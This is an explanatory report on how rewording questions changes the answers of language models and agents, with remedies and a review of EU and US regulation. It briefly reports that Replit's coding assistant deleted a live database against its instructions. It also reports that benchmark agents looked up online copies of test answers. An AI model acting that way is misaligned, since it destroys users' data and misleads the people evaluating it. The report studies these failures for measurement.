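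The chatbots responded to the lowest-risk and highest-risk questions as the clinicians would have wanted. ChatGPT and Claude always answered very-low-risk questions, such as requests for statistics, and no chatbot directly answered a very-high-risk one. The chatbots did not meaningfully distinguish between the levels of risk in the middle. Gemini was much less likely than the other two to answer directly, which is cautious but can leave a worried relative without useful information.

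This study tested repeats and levels of risk, not rephrasing. Its 100 repeats show how stable the replies are when the wording stays the same, but two people in equal danger rarely use the same words. One may write plainly about wanting to die, while another writes that their family would be better off without them. An ordinary equivalence check would reject this pair because the messages are not strict paraphrases. For a test that includes such pairs, clinicians would have to decide which messages call for the same response, such as asking about immediate safety and giving a crisis line number. The test would then count how often the chatbot failed to give that response. Counting only direct answers would miss bare refusals, which give the person no help.

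### Emergency calls, maintenance and transport

No published test seems to cover rephrasing in emergency calls, industrial hazards, equipment maintenance or transport procedures. The unsafe flips in medical triage are a reason to expect similar problems in emergency calls, but the rates may differ because callers speak under stress and call handlers ask questions in a set order.

Real wordings would matter a great deal in such a test. A bystander may say that a man who has collapsed is "snoring" when he is gasping because his heart has stopped. A model asked to paraphrase "abnormal breathing" might never use that word.

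Written procedures contain many prohibitions, and negation changed many answers in the studies of X-rays and legal wording described earlier. "Do not open the valve above 2 bar" and "Open the valve only at 2 bar or below" set the same limit, but only the first uses a negation. A maintenance test could give the model each version, ask whether a technician may open the valve at 3 bar, and count every change from "No" to "Yes" as an unsafe flip.

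### When the model acts

In the cases discussed so far, a person decided whether to act on the model's answer. An agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out steps itself, such as searching a database or cancelling a booking. The term has no agreed definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, point out that OpenAI emphasizes doing tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic emphasizes the model's control over its own steps and tools.

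When a request is reworded, an agent can give a different answer and act on it before anyone has read it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example in which one user asks for a flight "departing Friday morning" and gets the right one. A colleague writes "leaving on Friday AM", and the agent searches for the wrong date and books the wrong flight. An early misreading can also affect every later step, because the agent uses the result of one step to choose the next.

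In one real case, Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database although its instructions forbade this. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a test with rephrased instructions would have shown whether the assistant obeyed the ban consistently. That is plausible, but they give no evidence that the wording caused the deletion.

### Fifteen models with rephrased instructions

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require searching the web, using files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where the agent can change bookings and issue refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

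GPT-4o wrote five rephrasings of each task in the style of a hurried user, with abbreviations, typing errors and unfinished sentences. The researchers then calculated

prompt robustness = accuracy on rephrased instructions / accuracy on original instructions

and capped the result at 1. They calculated a similar ratio for technical faults, such as a database that does not respond.

In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the 15 agents' scores for prompt robustness, averaged over the two benchmarks, ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. Only two agents reached 0.95, compared with 12 for robustness to technical faults.

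Rephrasing mattered more on GAIA, where the ratio ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the most accurate agent completed 79.2% of the original tasks and had a ratio of 0.88. Another agent completed 73.3% and had a ratio of 0.96. Multiplying each agent's two figures gives about 70% for both on the rephrased tasks, so the first agent lost its advantage when users typed casually. The agent with the highest overall reliability score fell from 68.5% to about 53%. The only agent with a ratio of 1.00 completed 34.4% of the original tasks.

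Rabanser and colleagues suggest that rephrasing does less harm on τ-bench because an airline agent has few valid actions to choose from, so a slightly different reading of a request often leads to the same booking. On GAIA, a different reading can start a different web search and lead the agent further from the answer. If they are right, a good result in a tightly controlled system is weak evidence of how an agent with free access to the web will perform.

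Some of the drop on GAIA may have occurred because agents could find the answers online more easily with the original wording. The benchmark is public, and the researchers found agents going straight to online copies of the answers. They blocked the common copies before the final tests, but any that remained would make rephrasing look more harmful than it is.

The rephrasings were also not always equivalent to the originals. One original question is about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A sample rephrasing names France and Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out the country or its capital. The researchers removed very short rephrasings but don't describe a separate check for equivalence, so such errors could have raised or lowered the ratio.

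The experiment shows that agents coped with rare technical faults, but not that they generally handle faults better than rephrasing. The testing software interrupted 20% of an agent's requests to its tools. According to the published outline of the code, the software then retried each interrupted request up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. All three retries fail 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so a lasting fault would affect only about 2% of requests, whereas every rephrased task had different wording from the start.

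### Flips that cancel out

Like average accuracy, prompt robustness misses changes that cancel out. Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks in their original wording. The table shows what could happen when someone rephrases them:

| Newly failed | Newly completed | Total completed | Prompt robustness | Tasks with a changed result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 80 | 1 | 20 |
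| 20 | 20 | 80 | 1 | 40 |
| 10 | 15 | 85 | 1 (1.06 before the cap) | 25 |
| 10 | 0 | 70 | 0.88 | 10 |

The agent in the last row has the worst score, although results changed on more tasks for three agents with perfect scores.

This problem also occurs in practice. On Princeton's *taubench airline* page, GPT-5.5 completed 79.5% of the tasks and had a prompt robustness ratio of exactly 1.000, yet its results varied even when the wording stayed the same. The researchers score consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if every run has the same result and 0 if half of them succeed. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.829 over 26 tasks. One task can lower that average by at most 1/26, so at least five tasks must have succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

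Small differences between agents on τ-bench should also be interpreted cautiously. Princeton's *taubench airline* page for GPT-5.2 lists a ratio of 0.872. Because the model's accuracy was 60.3%, the gap between that ratio and 1.000 corresponds to a loss of about two tasks out of 26, which could easily be due to chance.

The ratio also treats all failures alike, so wrongly declining a refund counts the same as cancelling the wrong passenger's flight. Rabanser and colleagues measure broken rules separately, using GPT-4o as the judge. GPT-5.5 broke at least one rule in 6.4% of the airline tasks, and across all the models the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. The researchers exclude these figures from their overall reliability score because an average could hide rare but serious harm. They do not report how often rephrasing led an agent to break a rule, which would be the closest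 equivalent of an unsafe flip rate for actions.

### Why requirements should rise with autonomy

Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent needs to be more reliable when it has more freedom to act. A programmer who reviews suggested code can reject a bad suggestion, so an inconsistent assistant is mostly an annoyance. If nobody reviews the output, each failure takes effect. In their example, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it acts on its own.

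How much a review helps depends on the share of mistakes the reviewer catches. If an agent makes a mistake in 10% of tasks and the reviewer catches 90% of those mistakes, 1% of tasks end in an uncorrected mistake. Without the reviewer, the agent would have to be wrong in just 1% of tasks to do as well. If the reviewer catches only half the mistakes, 5% of tasks end in an uncorrected mistake.

The argument therefore depends on which errors the person can catch. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which some users misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent. Others hesitated to give it instructions because they could not tell how much it would do. A laboratory technician who approves a robot's plan without understanding the chemistry is also unlikely to catch its errors. A frightened caller who asks a chatbot what to do is even less likely to catch errors, even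 though the chatbot only gives advice.

How reliable a system must be should therefore depend on both its technical autonomy and the harm that an uncaught mistake could do. An agent that sorts holiday photographs without supervision can be fairly unreliable, but a system that only advises on chemical limits needs to be more reliable if its users tend to accept the first number they get. Aviation and process safety already set stricter limits for more dangerous failures.

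### Would a more capable model make the measure redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability still needs to be measured separately from accuracy, because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep designing harder tests as models improve. They accept that a perfect model would not need separate measures, since a model that always succeeds is also consistent under any wording. Imperfect agents with the same accuracy can differ as the steady and erratic models described earlier do, and a developer can reliably find and block only the steady agent's failures.

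Their results support the reply, at least for the models they tested. The five agents with an average accuracy above 70% had prompt robustness between 0.84 and 0.95, while the three below 30% had between 0.83 and 0.91. More capable agents were therefore only slightly more robust to rephrasing, although the newest models did somewhat better than their predecessors. The most recent models in the study came out in April and May 2026, and developers have since released stronger ones, so the relationship may have changed.

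The objection gets stronger as accuracy approaches 100%, because an agent that rarely fails under either wording can rarely get different results from the two. By the earlier bound on disagreement, an agent that is 80% accurate under each of two wordings can get different results on at most 40% of tasks, and one that is 99% accurate on at most 2%. A 2% rate might be tolerable for booking flights, but it could still mean frequent accidents for a robot that handles toxic chemicals.

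This limit also assumes that the agent is 99% accurate when users word the instructions themselves. An agent that reaches 99% on one carefully written version of each task could do much worse on other versions, and only a test with rephrased instructions would show this.

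## Ways to make answers steadier, and what they cost

A developer can make answers change less often under rephrasing by rewriting the question before it reaches the model, by changing the model itself, or by comparing several answers before anyone acts on one. Each method can also make wrong answers steadier, so greater consistency is an improvement only if accuracy does not fall.

### Rewriting the question

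Sadanandan and Behzadan tested a way to standardise questions about chest X-rays. Their software searches each question for one of 14 findings or a common synonym, then replaces the whole question with "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?" For example, "Big heart?" becomes a question about cardiomegaly. On American X-rays, this reduced MedGemma-4B's flip rate from 15.6% to 12.4%, but its accuracy also fell, from 78.2% to 77.6%.

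One might expect a larger gain, because two wordings that become the same text should get the same answer at temperature zero. Most of the remaining flips must therefore come from questions whose wordings did not all become identical. The software recognised no finding in 12% of cases and left those questions unchanged. If each wording independently had a 12% chance of going unrecognised, 47% of questions with five wordings would include at least one unrecognised wording.

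Standardising a question can also remove details that matter. The template holds only a finding, so "Is the pneumothorax smaller than yesterday?" would lose the comparison. "Can pneumothorax be ruled out?" would turn into the opposite question, and a doctor who read the reply as an answer to the original would draw the wrong conclusion. The software also maps "collapsed lung" to pneumothorax, although some doctors use similar words for atelectasis. A doctor who meant atelectasis would get a consistent answer to the wrong question, and that answer would pass a flip test. Showing users the rewritten question before answering it would catch some of these errors.

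### Several wordings in one prompt

Another option is to put other wordings of the user's question in the same prompt as the original. Lauriola, Campese and Moschitti (2025), in *Analyzing and Improving Coherence of Large Language Models in Question Answering*, tried this at Amazon with four open models. In one test, their system searched a database of 38 million questions for the five closest to the user's and added them to the prompt for Mixtral-8x7B. Accuracy on 500 general questions rose from 73.5% to 79.3%. When Mixtral wrote the extra wordings itself, accuracy reached 78.0%, but this requires another call to the model. The search takes a few milliseconds.

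A larger test shows where the steadier answers went. Lauriola and colleagues put 5,518 factual questions to Mixtral in five wordings each, with and without five further wordings in the prompt:

| Result across five wordings | Question alone | Extra wordings in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 621 | 1,059 |
| Sometimes right | 868 | 263 |
| Always wrong | 4,029 | 4,196 |

The extra wordings removed 605 questions from the middle row. The number always answered correctly rose by 438, and the number always answered wrongly rose by 167. Two of the other three models also got more questions wrong every time. One of them, Smaug-72b, fell from 83.6% to 72.3% accuracy on a different set of questions. A developer therefore can't assume that the method will help a particular model, and all four models are now old.

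Faghih and colleagues had seven models reword SimpleQA questions before answering them. Six gave more right answers, which the researchers count as an improvement. But GPT-3.5 also gave many more wrong answers, because it declined to answer far less often. Its right answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% and its wrong answers from 39.5% to 68.2%. That is about nine extra wrong answers for each extra right one, which is far too many for a health chatbot. GPT-4.1's right answers rose by 2.4 percentage points and its wrong answers by only 0.2.

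### Switching off Feature 3818

Anyone who runs an open model on their own machines can also intervene in its computation. Sadanandan and Behzadan set Feature 3818, which responds to some aspect of a question's phrasing, to zero for every question that MedGemma-4B received. Unlike their earlier experiment, this needs no second wording for comparison. They tested it alone and together with standardising:

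| | Flips, American X-rays | Accuracy | Flips, Spanish X-rays | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 15.6% | 78.2% | 42.4% | 69.1% |
| Standardised questions | 12.4% | 77.6% | 35.2% | 68.4% |
| Feature 3818 off | 10.8% | 76.9% | 33.8% | 67.6% |
| Both | 9.2% | 76.1% | 30.5% | 66.8% |

Switching off another feature that was about as active left the American flip rate at 15.4%, so the effect is specific to Feature 3818. The reduction in flips was largest for changes of framing, from 28.4% to 17.6%, and smallest for synonyms, from 7.2% to 5.8%. When a blank image replaced the X-ray, the model kept the same answer slightly less often than before, so it did not become steadier by ignoring the X-ray. The extra computation added 12 milliseconds to a reply that took 624 milliseconds.

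On the American test of 4,407 questions, the model with both remedies got about 90 more answers wrong, but its answers flipped on about 280 fewer questions. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the kind of error, which Sadanandan and Behzadan did not report. If the feature makes the model less likely to answer "Yes", as they believe, switching it off might produce more false alarms and fewer missed findings. A hospital would need to measure both. It would also need access to the model's internal activations, which companies that sell models over the internet do not normally provide, and it would have to repeat the work for each new version.

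### Training for agreement

A more lasting remedy is to train the model to give similar answers to equivalent wordings. Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce a number called the loss, so the developer needs a loss that is high when the answers differ. In their paper on retraining MedGemma-4B, Sadanandan and Behzadan used

loss = disagreement + λ × error

where λ sets the weight of the error term (they used 1). If p and q are the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" under two wordings, then

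disagreement = ½ × [KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p)]

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The disagreement is zero when the two wordings get the same probabilities. If "Yes" has a probability of 90% under one wording and 40% under the other, it is 0.65. The error term is

error = −log p(correct answer) − log q(correct answer)

and it grows as the model gives the correct answer a lower probability.

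Without the error term, MedGemma-4B learned to answer "Yes" to every question, which made its answers perfectly consistent but no more accurate than guessing. The error term heavily penalises always answering "Yes". If the correct answer is "No" and a model gives "Yes" a probability of 99.9% under both wordings, its disagreement is zero but its error is 13.8.

Sadanandan and Behzadan used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small number of new ones. They added 4.4 million parameters, about 0.1% of the model's total, to layers 15 to 19 and trained them on 500 pairs of wordings. On 158 questions about American X-rays, flips fell from 23 to 7 and correct answers from 133 to 130. On 250 questions about Spanish X-rays, which were not in the training data, the flip rate fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%.

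The researchers chose the middle layers because Feature 3818 is in layer 17. Training layers 0 to 10 worked slightly better, so finding where the fault appeared did not identify the best layers to train. The average shift in the gap between "Yes" and "No" fell from 1.87 to 0.26 with layers 0 to 10, and to 0.38 with the middle layers.

*PSF-Med* compares the version trained in layers 15 to 19 with one trained in all 34 layers. Each cell gives accuracy, then the flip rate per rephrasing:

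| | American X-rays | Spanish | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original MedGemma-4B | 88.3% / 6.7% | 59.0% / 13.1% | 57.2% / 12.7% |
| Five layers trained | 89.9% / 4.2% | 82.1% / 7.5% | 74.7% / 8.5% |
| All layers trained | 84.3% / 3.3% | 40.0% / 10.3% | 53.5% / 5.8% |

A developer who looked only at American flip rates would choose the version with all layers trained, which did far worse on the Spanish images than the model before training. On the Vietnamese images, it again flipped less than the five-layer version but was 21 points less accurate. Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest, but did not test, that it memorised patterns in the text of the questions. This is plausible because more trainable parameters make memorising easier. Training layers 0 to 10 succeeded in the other paper, which also suggests that training few parameters may matter more than which ones are trained.

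Large laboratories have tried related methods on much bigger models. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind recorded a model's answer to a plain question, then trained the model to give the same answer when the user also expressed a preference for a wrong option. In a variant, they trained the model to match its internal activations on the plain question instead of its answer. Both methods made Gemini 2.5 Flash less likely to give in to the user, and matching the answers did not reduce its accuracy on a general test of knowledge. Training on answers from an older, weaker model nearly always gave worse results.

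This approach needs no answer key, so it is easy to apply to many questions. But without a key, if the model's answer to the plain question is wrong, the training teaches it to repeat that answer whatever the user adds. Irpan and colleagues tested added opinions and attempts to get round safety rules, but did not test rephrased questions. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites experiments by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made a model's existing faults worse.

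Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should nevertheless make consistency a general goal of training, because training on one answer at a time cannot penalise a contradiction between two answers. They accept that a model might avoid contradicting itself by becoming vague or overcautious, and that it might fail to adapt its answer when the context should change it. To address these risks, they propose training for consistency and ordinary performance together, much as Sadanandan and Behzadan did.

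Switching to a larger model is a less dependable way to make answers steadier. *Exploring Coherence of LLMs in Multilingual Question Answering*, by Campese and Lauriola, tested models in six languages. Moving from the 80-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to the 235-billion-parameter version raised accuracy from 35.1% to 41.3%, but the similarity of answers to equivalent questions fell from 49.1 to 46.1 on a scale where identical answers score 100.

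Letting a model look up documents before it answers doesn't always help either. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that equivalent questions can still get different recommendations from the same evidence. In *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), training that rewarded both similar and correct answers made systems that look up documents more consistent and accurate.

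### Asking five ways and taking a vote

Software can also put a question to the model in five wordings and return the most common answer. Suppose that a yes/no question about a drug interaction gets "safe" three times and "unsafe" twice. The user sees "safe". Whether the vote makes that answer more reliable depends on how often the model is right about this particular question. If each wording has the same chance of a right answer, independently of the others, the results are:

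| Right under one wording | Vote of five is right |
|---|---|
| 90% | 99% |
| 80% | 94% |
| 60% | 68% |
| 40% | 32% |
| 20% | 6% |

A majority vote across five wordings corrects occasional errors if each wording is right more than half the time, but below that rate it discards occasional right answers. If the wordings err independently, a user with a 40% chance of good advice from one wording has a 32% chance from the vote. If the wordings always succeed or fail together, the vote is no more accurate than a single answer.

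The results from Faghih and colleagues fit this pattern. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all 13 models got most questions right, and the vote was 2 to 5 points more accurate than the average wording for each model. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions on which no model reached 40%, the vote was slightly less accurate than the average wording for 11 of the 13. For SimpleQA, the researchers voted on the answers' grades, not on the answers themselves. A vote on answers might do better, because wrong answers can differ from each other and split the vote.

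Voting looks much less useful when its accuracy is compared with accuracy on the original wording. Across 52 combinations of model and benchmark, voting raised accuracy by more than a point in 5 and lowered it by more than a point in 27. The original wordings were often easier for the models than the paraphrases. GPT-4.1 got 94.0% of the GSM8K problems right in their original wording, 89.7% on average across wordings and 93.6% by vote. Patients and pupils do not write like benchmark writers, so average accuracy across wordings is probably the fairer comparison for them.

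Adding votes helps less when the votes are correlated. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for this loss, which works the same way as the loss from correlated rephrasings of a question in a test. With a correlation of 0.3, five votes carry as much information as 2.3 independent ones, and no number of votes can carry more than 3.3 independent ones would. Voting can still raise accuracy a lot when errors are nearly independent. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a result in which voting over repeated answers to the same wording raised accuracy on GSM8K by 17.9 points, though it also reports that the gain shrinks as models improve.

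Asking a question in five wordings takes five calls to the model, plus at least one to write the paraphrases and more if the software checks that they are equivalent. If the five calls run at the same time, the user waits about twice as long as for a single answer. If they run in sequence, the wait is about six times as long. The delay would hardly matter when marking an essay, but it could matter during an emergency call.

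### Treating disagreement as a warning

The vote on the drug interaction does not show that two of the five wordings produced "unsafe". A more cautious system would withhold the answer or pass the question to a pharmacist. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) sets out rules of this kind for groups of five models. The group answers only if enough models agree, with the minimum set at three, four or five. The same rules can be applied to five wordings.

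Suppose a chatbot gets 1,600 yes/no questions a week. It answers 1,120 of them correctly under every wording and 160 incorrectly under every wording. On the other 320, each wording is as likely to produce the right answer as the wrong one.

| The chatbot answers if | Right | Wrong | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 agree | 1,280 | 320 | 0 |
| At least 4 of 5 agree | 1,180 | 220 | 200 |
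| All 5 agree | 1,130 | 170 | 300 |

The strictest rule nearly halves the number of wrong answers. A buyer should ask what share of questions such a system answers (its coverage) and what share of those answers is wrong. Here the figures are 81% and 13%. The rule cannot catch the 160 consistent errors, because all five answers to those questions agree.

In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, 15% to 30% of multiple-choice questions got at least two different answers across their paraphrases. Real systems that send such questions for review might send a similar share. For a service with 1,000 questions a day, that would mean 150 to 300 reviews, or 7.5 to 15 hours of work at three minutes each. The share differs widely between models and subjects. For GPT-4.1, Faghih and colleagues found conflicting grades on 8% of one set of mathematics problems and 30% of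 SimpleQA questions. Testing more wordings catches more unstable answers but also creates more work, including false alarms from paraphrases that changed the meaning.

Letting the model decide when to withhold an answer would take less computation, but models are poor at it. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) tested three small Llama models on medical questions they could decline to answer. Without worked examples, the smallest got 36% right but declined only 1.4% of the time. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites evidence that a model's stated confidence is also an unreliable signal. Comparing answers across wordings, by contrast, does not depend on the model's own assessment.

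When a model's answers to rephrased questions disagree, asking the user for missing information is sometimes better than passing the question to a person. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) separates cases in which a clinical model should ask for missing information from those it should hand to a clinician. If a chatbot's advice about a headache changes with the wording, the reason may be that the patient hasn't said how suddenly the headache began. Asking would take a few seconds and might resolve the disagreement without a clinician.

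### Forms, fixed instructions and human review

Some products can avoid free wording. A structured intake form could have patients choose from lists of answers to say where the pain is, when it began and whether it came on suddenly. Software would then put the choices into one fixed prompt, so two patients who chose the same answers would get the same advice, apart from run-to-run variation. An exam board can fix the marking instructions for a whole exam, and a maintenance system can have the technician select a valve and enter a pressure.

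A form would also collect facts that people leave out, which was a larger problem than wording in the trial by Bean and colleagues. But none of the research described here tested how intake forms affect flips, and the standardised X-ray questions are only a rough guide. A form also moves part of the problem to the patient, who may not know whether a headache that built up over ten minutes counts as "sudden". If no option fits, the patient may pick the nearest one and lose the detail that mattered. A free-text box would preserve such details, provided that a person reads it or the software uses it only to make the advice more cautious. Questions that fit no category should also go to a person, not straight to the model as 12% did in the X-ray test.

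Reviewers need to see the patient's original words, because they cannot tell from a standardised question and the model's answer that the software dropped a detail. Reviewers also make mistakes. If they settle 90% of the chatbot's 300 disputed questions correctly, they get 30 wrong, which brings the week's total to 200 wrong answers. The other 170 are among the 1,300 answers that nobody reviewed, so even perfect reviewers would not catch them. Someone therefore has to check a random sample of the agreed answers too. In this example, a sample of 100 would contain about 13 errors that comparing wordings had not flagged.

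## What regulators require today

Developers can choose whether to use any of these remedies unless a law or regulator requires it. As of December 2026, no major rule on AI in health care, education or safety-critical work in the European Union, the United States or Britain appears to limit how often an answer may change when someone rewords the question. Several rules require in general terms that systems be consistent, reliable or robust. A few contain numbers, but none of those numbers measure how often answers change.

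### Article 15 of the EU's AI Act

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Its most detailed requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. *Article 15* of the Act (European Commission) requires these systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle".

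This probably does not require a system to give the same answer to every rewording. A system that is 90% accurate every month has consistent accuracy, even if many of its individual answers depend on the wording. On this reading, the steady and erratic models described earlier would both pass. But one could argue that the erratic model fails because it is not robust. No authority has had to choose between these readings, because the article does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

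Paragraph 4 of the article comes closer to addressing rephrasing. High-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to "errors, faults or inconsistencies", particularly those that arise when the system interacts with people. Giving different answers to two patients who describe the same symptoms in different words seems to be such an inconsistency. But "as resilient as possible" is not a figure a company can test against. The paragraph also mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, and sending disputed answers to a person would arguably count as one.

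The EU Artificial Intelligence Act has separate paragraphs on resilience and on deliberate attacks, which include inputs designed to make a model fail. Ordinary rephrasing, such as a patient typing casually, is not an attack, so it falls under the resilience paragraph, which is vaguer. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal problems and shortcomings in both sets of provisions.

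Companies must also state their system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. The article does not prescribe an accuracy measure or require companies to publish a flip rate, so a company could report only its system's accuracy on one wording of each question. For GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA, accuracy on one wording was about 18 points higher than the share of questions it answered correctly in every wording.

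According to *Recital 74*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the appropriate level depends on what a system is for and on the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The state of the art for consistency under rephrasing is hard to identify because flip rates in PSF-Med varied so much with the model and the origin of the X-rays.

### Which uses count as high-risk

The Act classifies a system by its intended use, so the same language model can be high-risk in one product and not in another. The table draws on examples in the European Commission's *Education and vocational training* and *Essential Services*, and the amended definitions in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which changed the Act in July.

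| Area | High-risk | Not high-risk under this heading |
|---|---|---|
| Education | Marking work that counts towards a final grade; deciding admissions; a learning assistant whose reports help a teacher set grades | A language app that leads to no certificate; a learning companion that plays no part in grades |
| Emergencies | Ranking emergency calls by urgency; prompting a call handler; setting the order of patients in an emergency department | Transcribing a call and picking out keywords |
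| Critical infrastructure | A component that prevents danger, or whose failure would endanger people or property | Software that only assists users or improves efficiency, if its failure endangers nobody |
| Medical devices | An AI device, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under medical device law | A device that needs no outside assessment |

These boundaries leave out some of the problems described earlier. A tutor that explains fractions badly to pupils with limited English is not high-risk if its output never affects a grade. A transcription tool is not high-risk either, although a keyword it misses could change how the call handler judges the call.

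The European Commission counts a chatbot as high-risk if it sorts messages to an emergency mental health service by urgency. That example does not cover a general chatbot that receives the same message from someone at home. Many conversations in which people tell ChatGPT about thoughts of self-harm would therefore fall outside the high-risk category that seems to fit them best.

Laboratory robots may be regulated differently, because the July amendments removed machinery from the products to which the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

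Companies that supply systems for education, emergency triage or critical infrastructure assess those systems themselves before selling them. Outside bodies assess many medical devices, but among the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include education and emergency calls, they currently have a role only for biometric systems such as face recognition. National authorities can investigate a system after it goes on sale. If the same corporate group made both the system and the general-purpose model behind it, the Commission's AI Office usually supervises the system instead of them.

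### When Article 15 applies

The high-risk requirements should have started to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready:

| Systems | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|
| Education, emergency triage, critical infrastructure and other uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices and other regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

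As of December 2026, Article 15 is law, but no company has to comply with it yet. The Act takes full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament's researchers updated in October 2026.

If a company puts a marking system on the market before 2 December 2027, the requirements apply only once the system's design changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they change. The amendments do not specify whether replacing one language model with a newer one counts as a significant change. This would matter for rephrasing, because rewordings that did not affect the old model's output may affect the new one's.

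The requirements for medical devices could also become lighter. By 2 August 2027 the European Commission must specify where existing product law protects people well enough to limit parts of the AI Act, including Article 15. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would separately simplify medical device law and change the AI Act's list of regulated products. Under the amendments of July 2026, the high-risk requirements still apply directly to medical devices.

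### The missing test methods

The EU expects harmonised standards to turn general requirements into tests. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write these technical documents at the European Commission's request. If the Commission finds that a standard reflects the law, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that follows the standard then benefits from a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities start by assuming it complies.

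One such standard, EN 18286, is ready. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and the Commission announced on 19 October that the Official Journal had listed it, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The standard covers quality management, such as how a company documents its work and controls changes to a system, so a company could follow it closely without ever testing the system on reworded questions.

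The accuracy and robustness standards are the natural place for a rephrasing test, but neither is finished. DIN, Germany's standards institute, lists the accuracy standard in its *AI trustworthiness framework* as a project that began on 4 August 2026, and gives the same date for robustness. The first high-risk systems must comply 16 months after that date.

The accuracy standard will contain terms, requirements and guidance for AI systems in any sector, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. A standard that broad is unlikely to set separate limits for emergency triage and essay marking. It could still set out how companies should measure the effect of wording and report it in a comparable way, which would be more than Article 15 does.

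Outsiders have trouble following how the EU's standards for AI are developed. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the European Commission to make the process more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

Even before the AI Act's requirements apply to medical software in the EU, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to design such software for repeatability, reliability and performance in line with its intended use. A model that always gives the same answer to the same words would be repeatable, but it could still change its answer when someone rewords the question. An assessor could treat such a change as a failure of reliability, but the regulation gives no figure for how many such failures are acceptable.

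### Medical software in the United States

American law regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most higher-risk products before sale. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that helps health professionals make decisions, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption.

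Software must meet four conditions to qualify. It must work with medical information, and its recommendations must be for health professionals. It cannot analyse medical images or certain medical signals, according to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley. Finally, so that they do not rely mainly on the software, professionals must be able to "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, as quoted in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

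The exemption divides the systems in this field roughly as follows:

- A product that answers doctors' questions about X-rays cannot use it, because it analyses images.
- A product that suggests treatments to doctors from written notes can use it if doctors can check the reasons.
- A symptom checker for patients cannot use it, because patients are not health professionals.
- A general chatbot normally does not need it, because its maker does not offer it for diagnosis or treatment.

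General chatbots leave the widest gap. Many Americans ask them about their health, but whether device law applies depends mainly on the use the maker intends, not on how people use the product. A chatbot could come under device law if its maker began advertising it as a way to diagnose chest pain, even if the software stayed the same.

The condition that a doctor can review the reasons for a recommendation offers some protection against wrong answers, but much less against answers that change when the question is reworded. A doctor who asks once sees only one recommendation, and the reasons given for it may look sound even if another wording would have reversed it.

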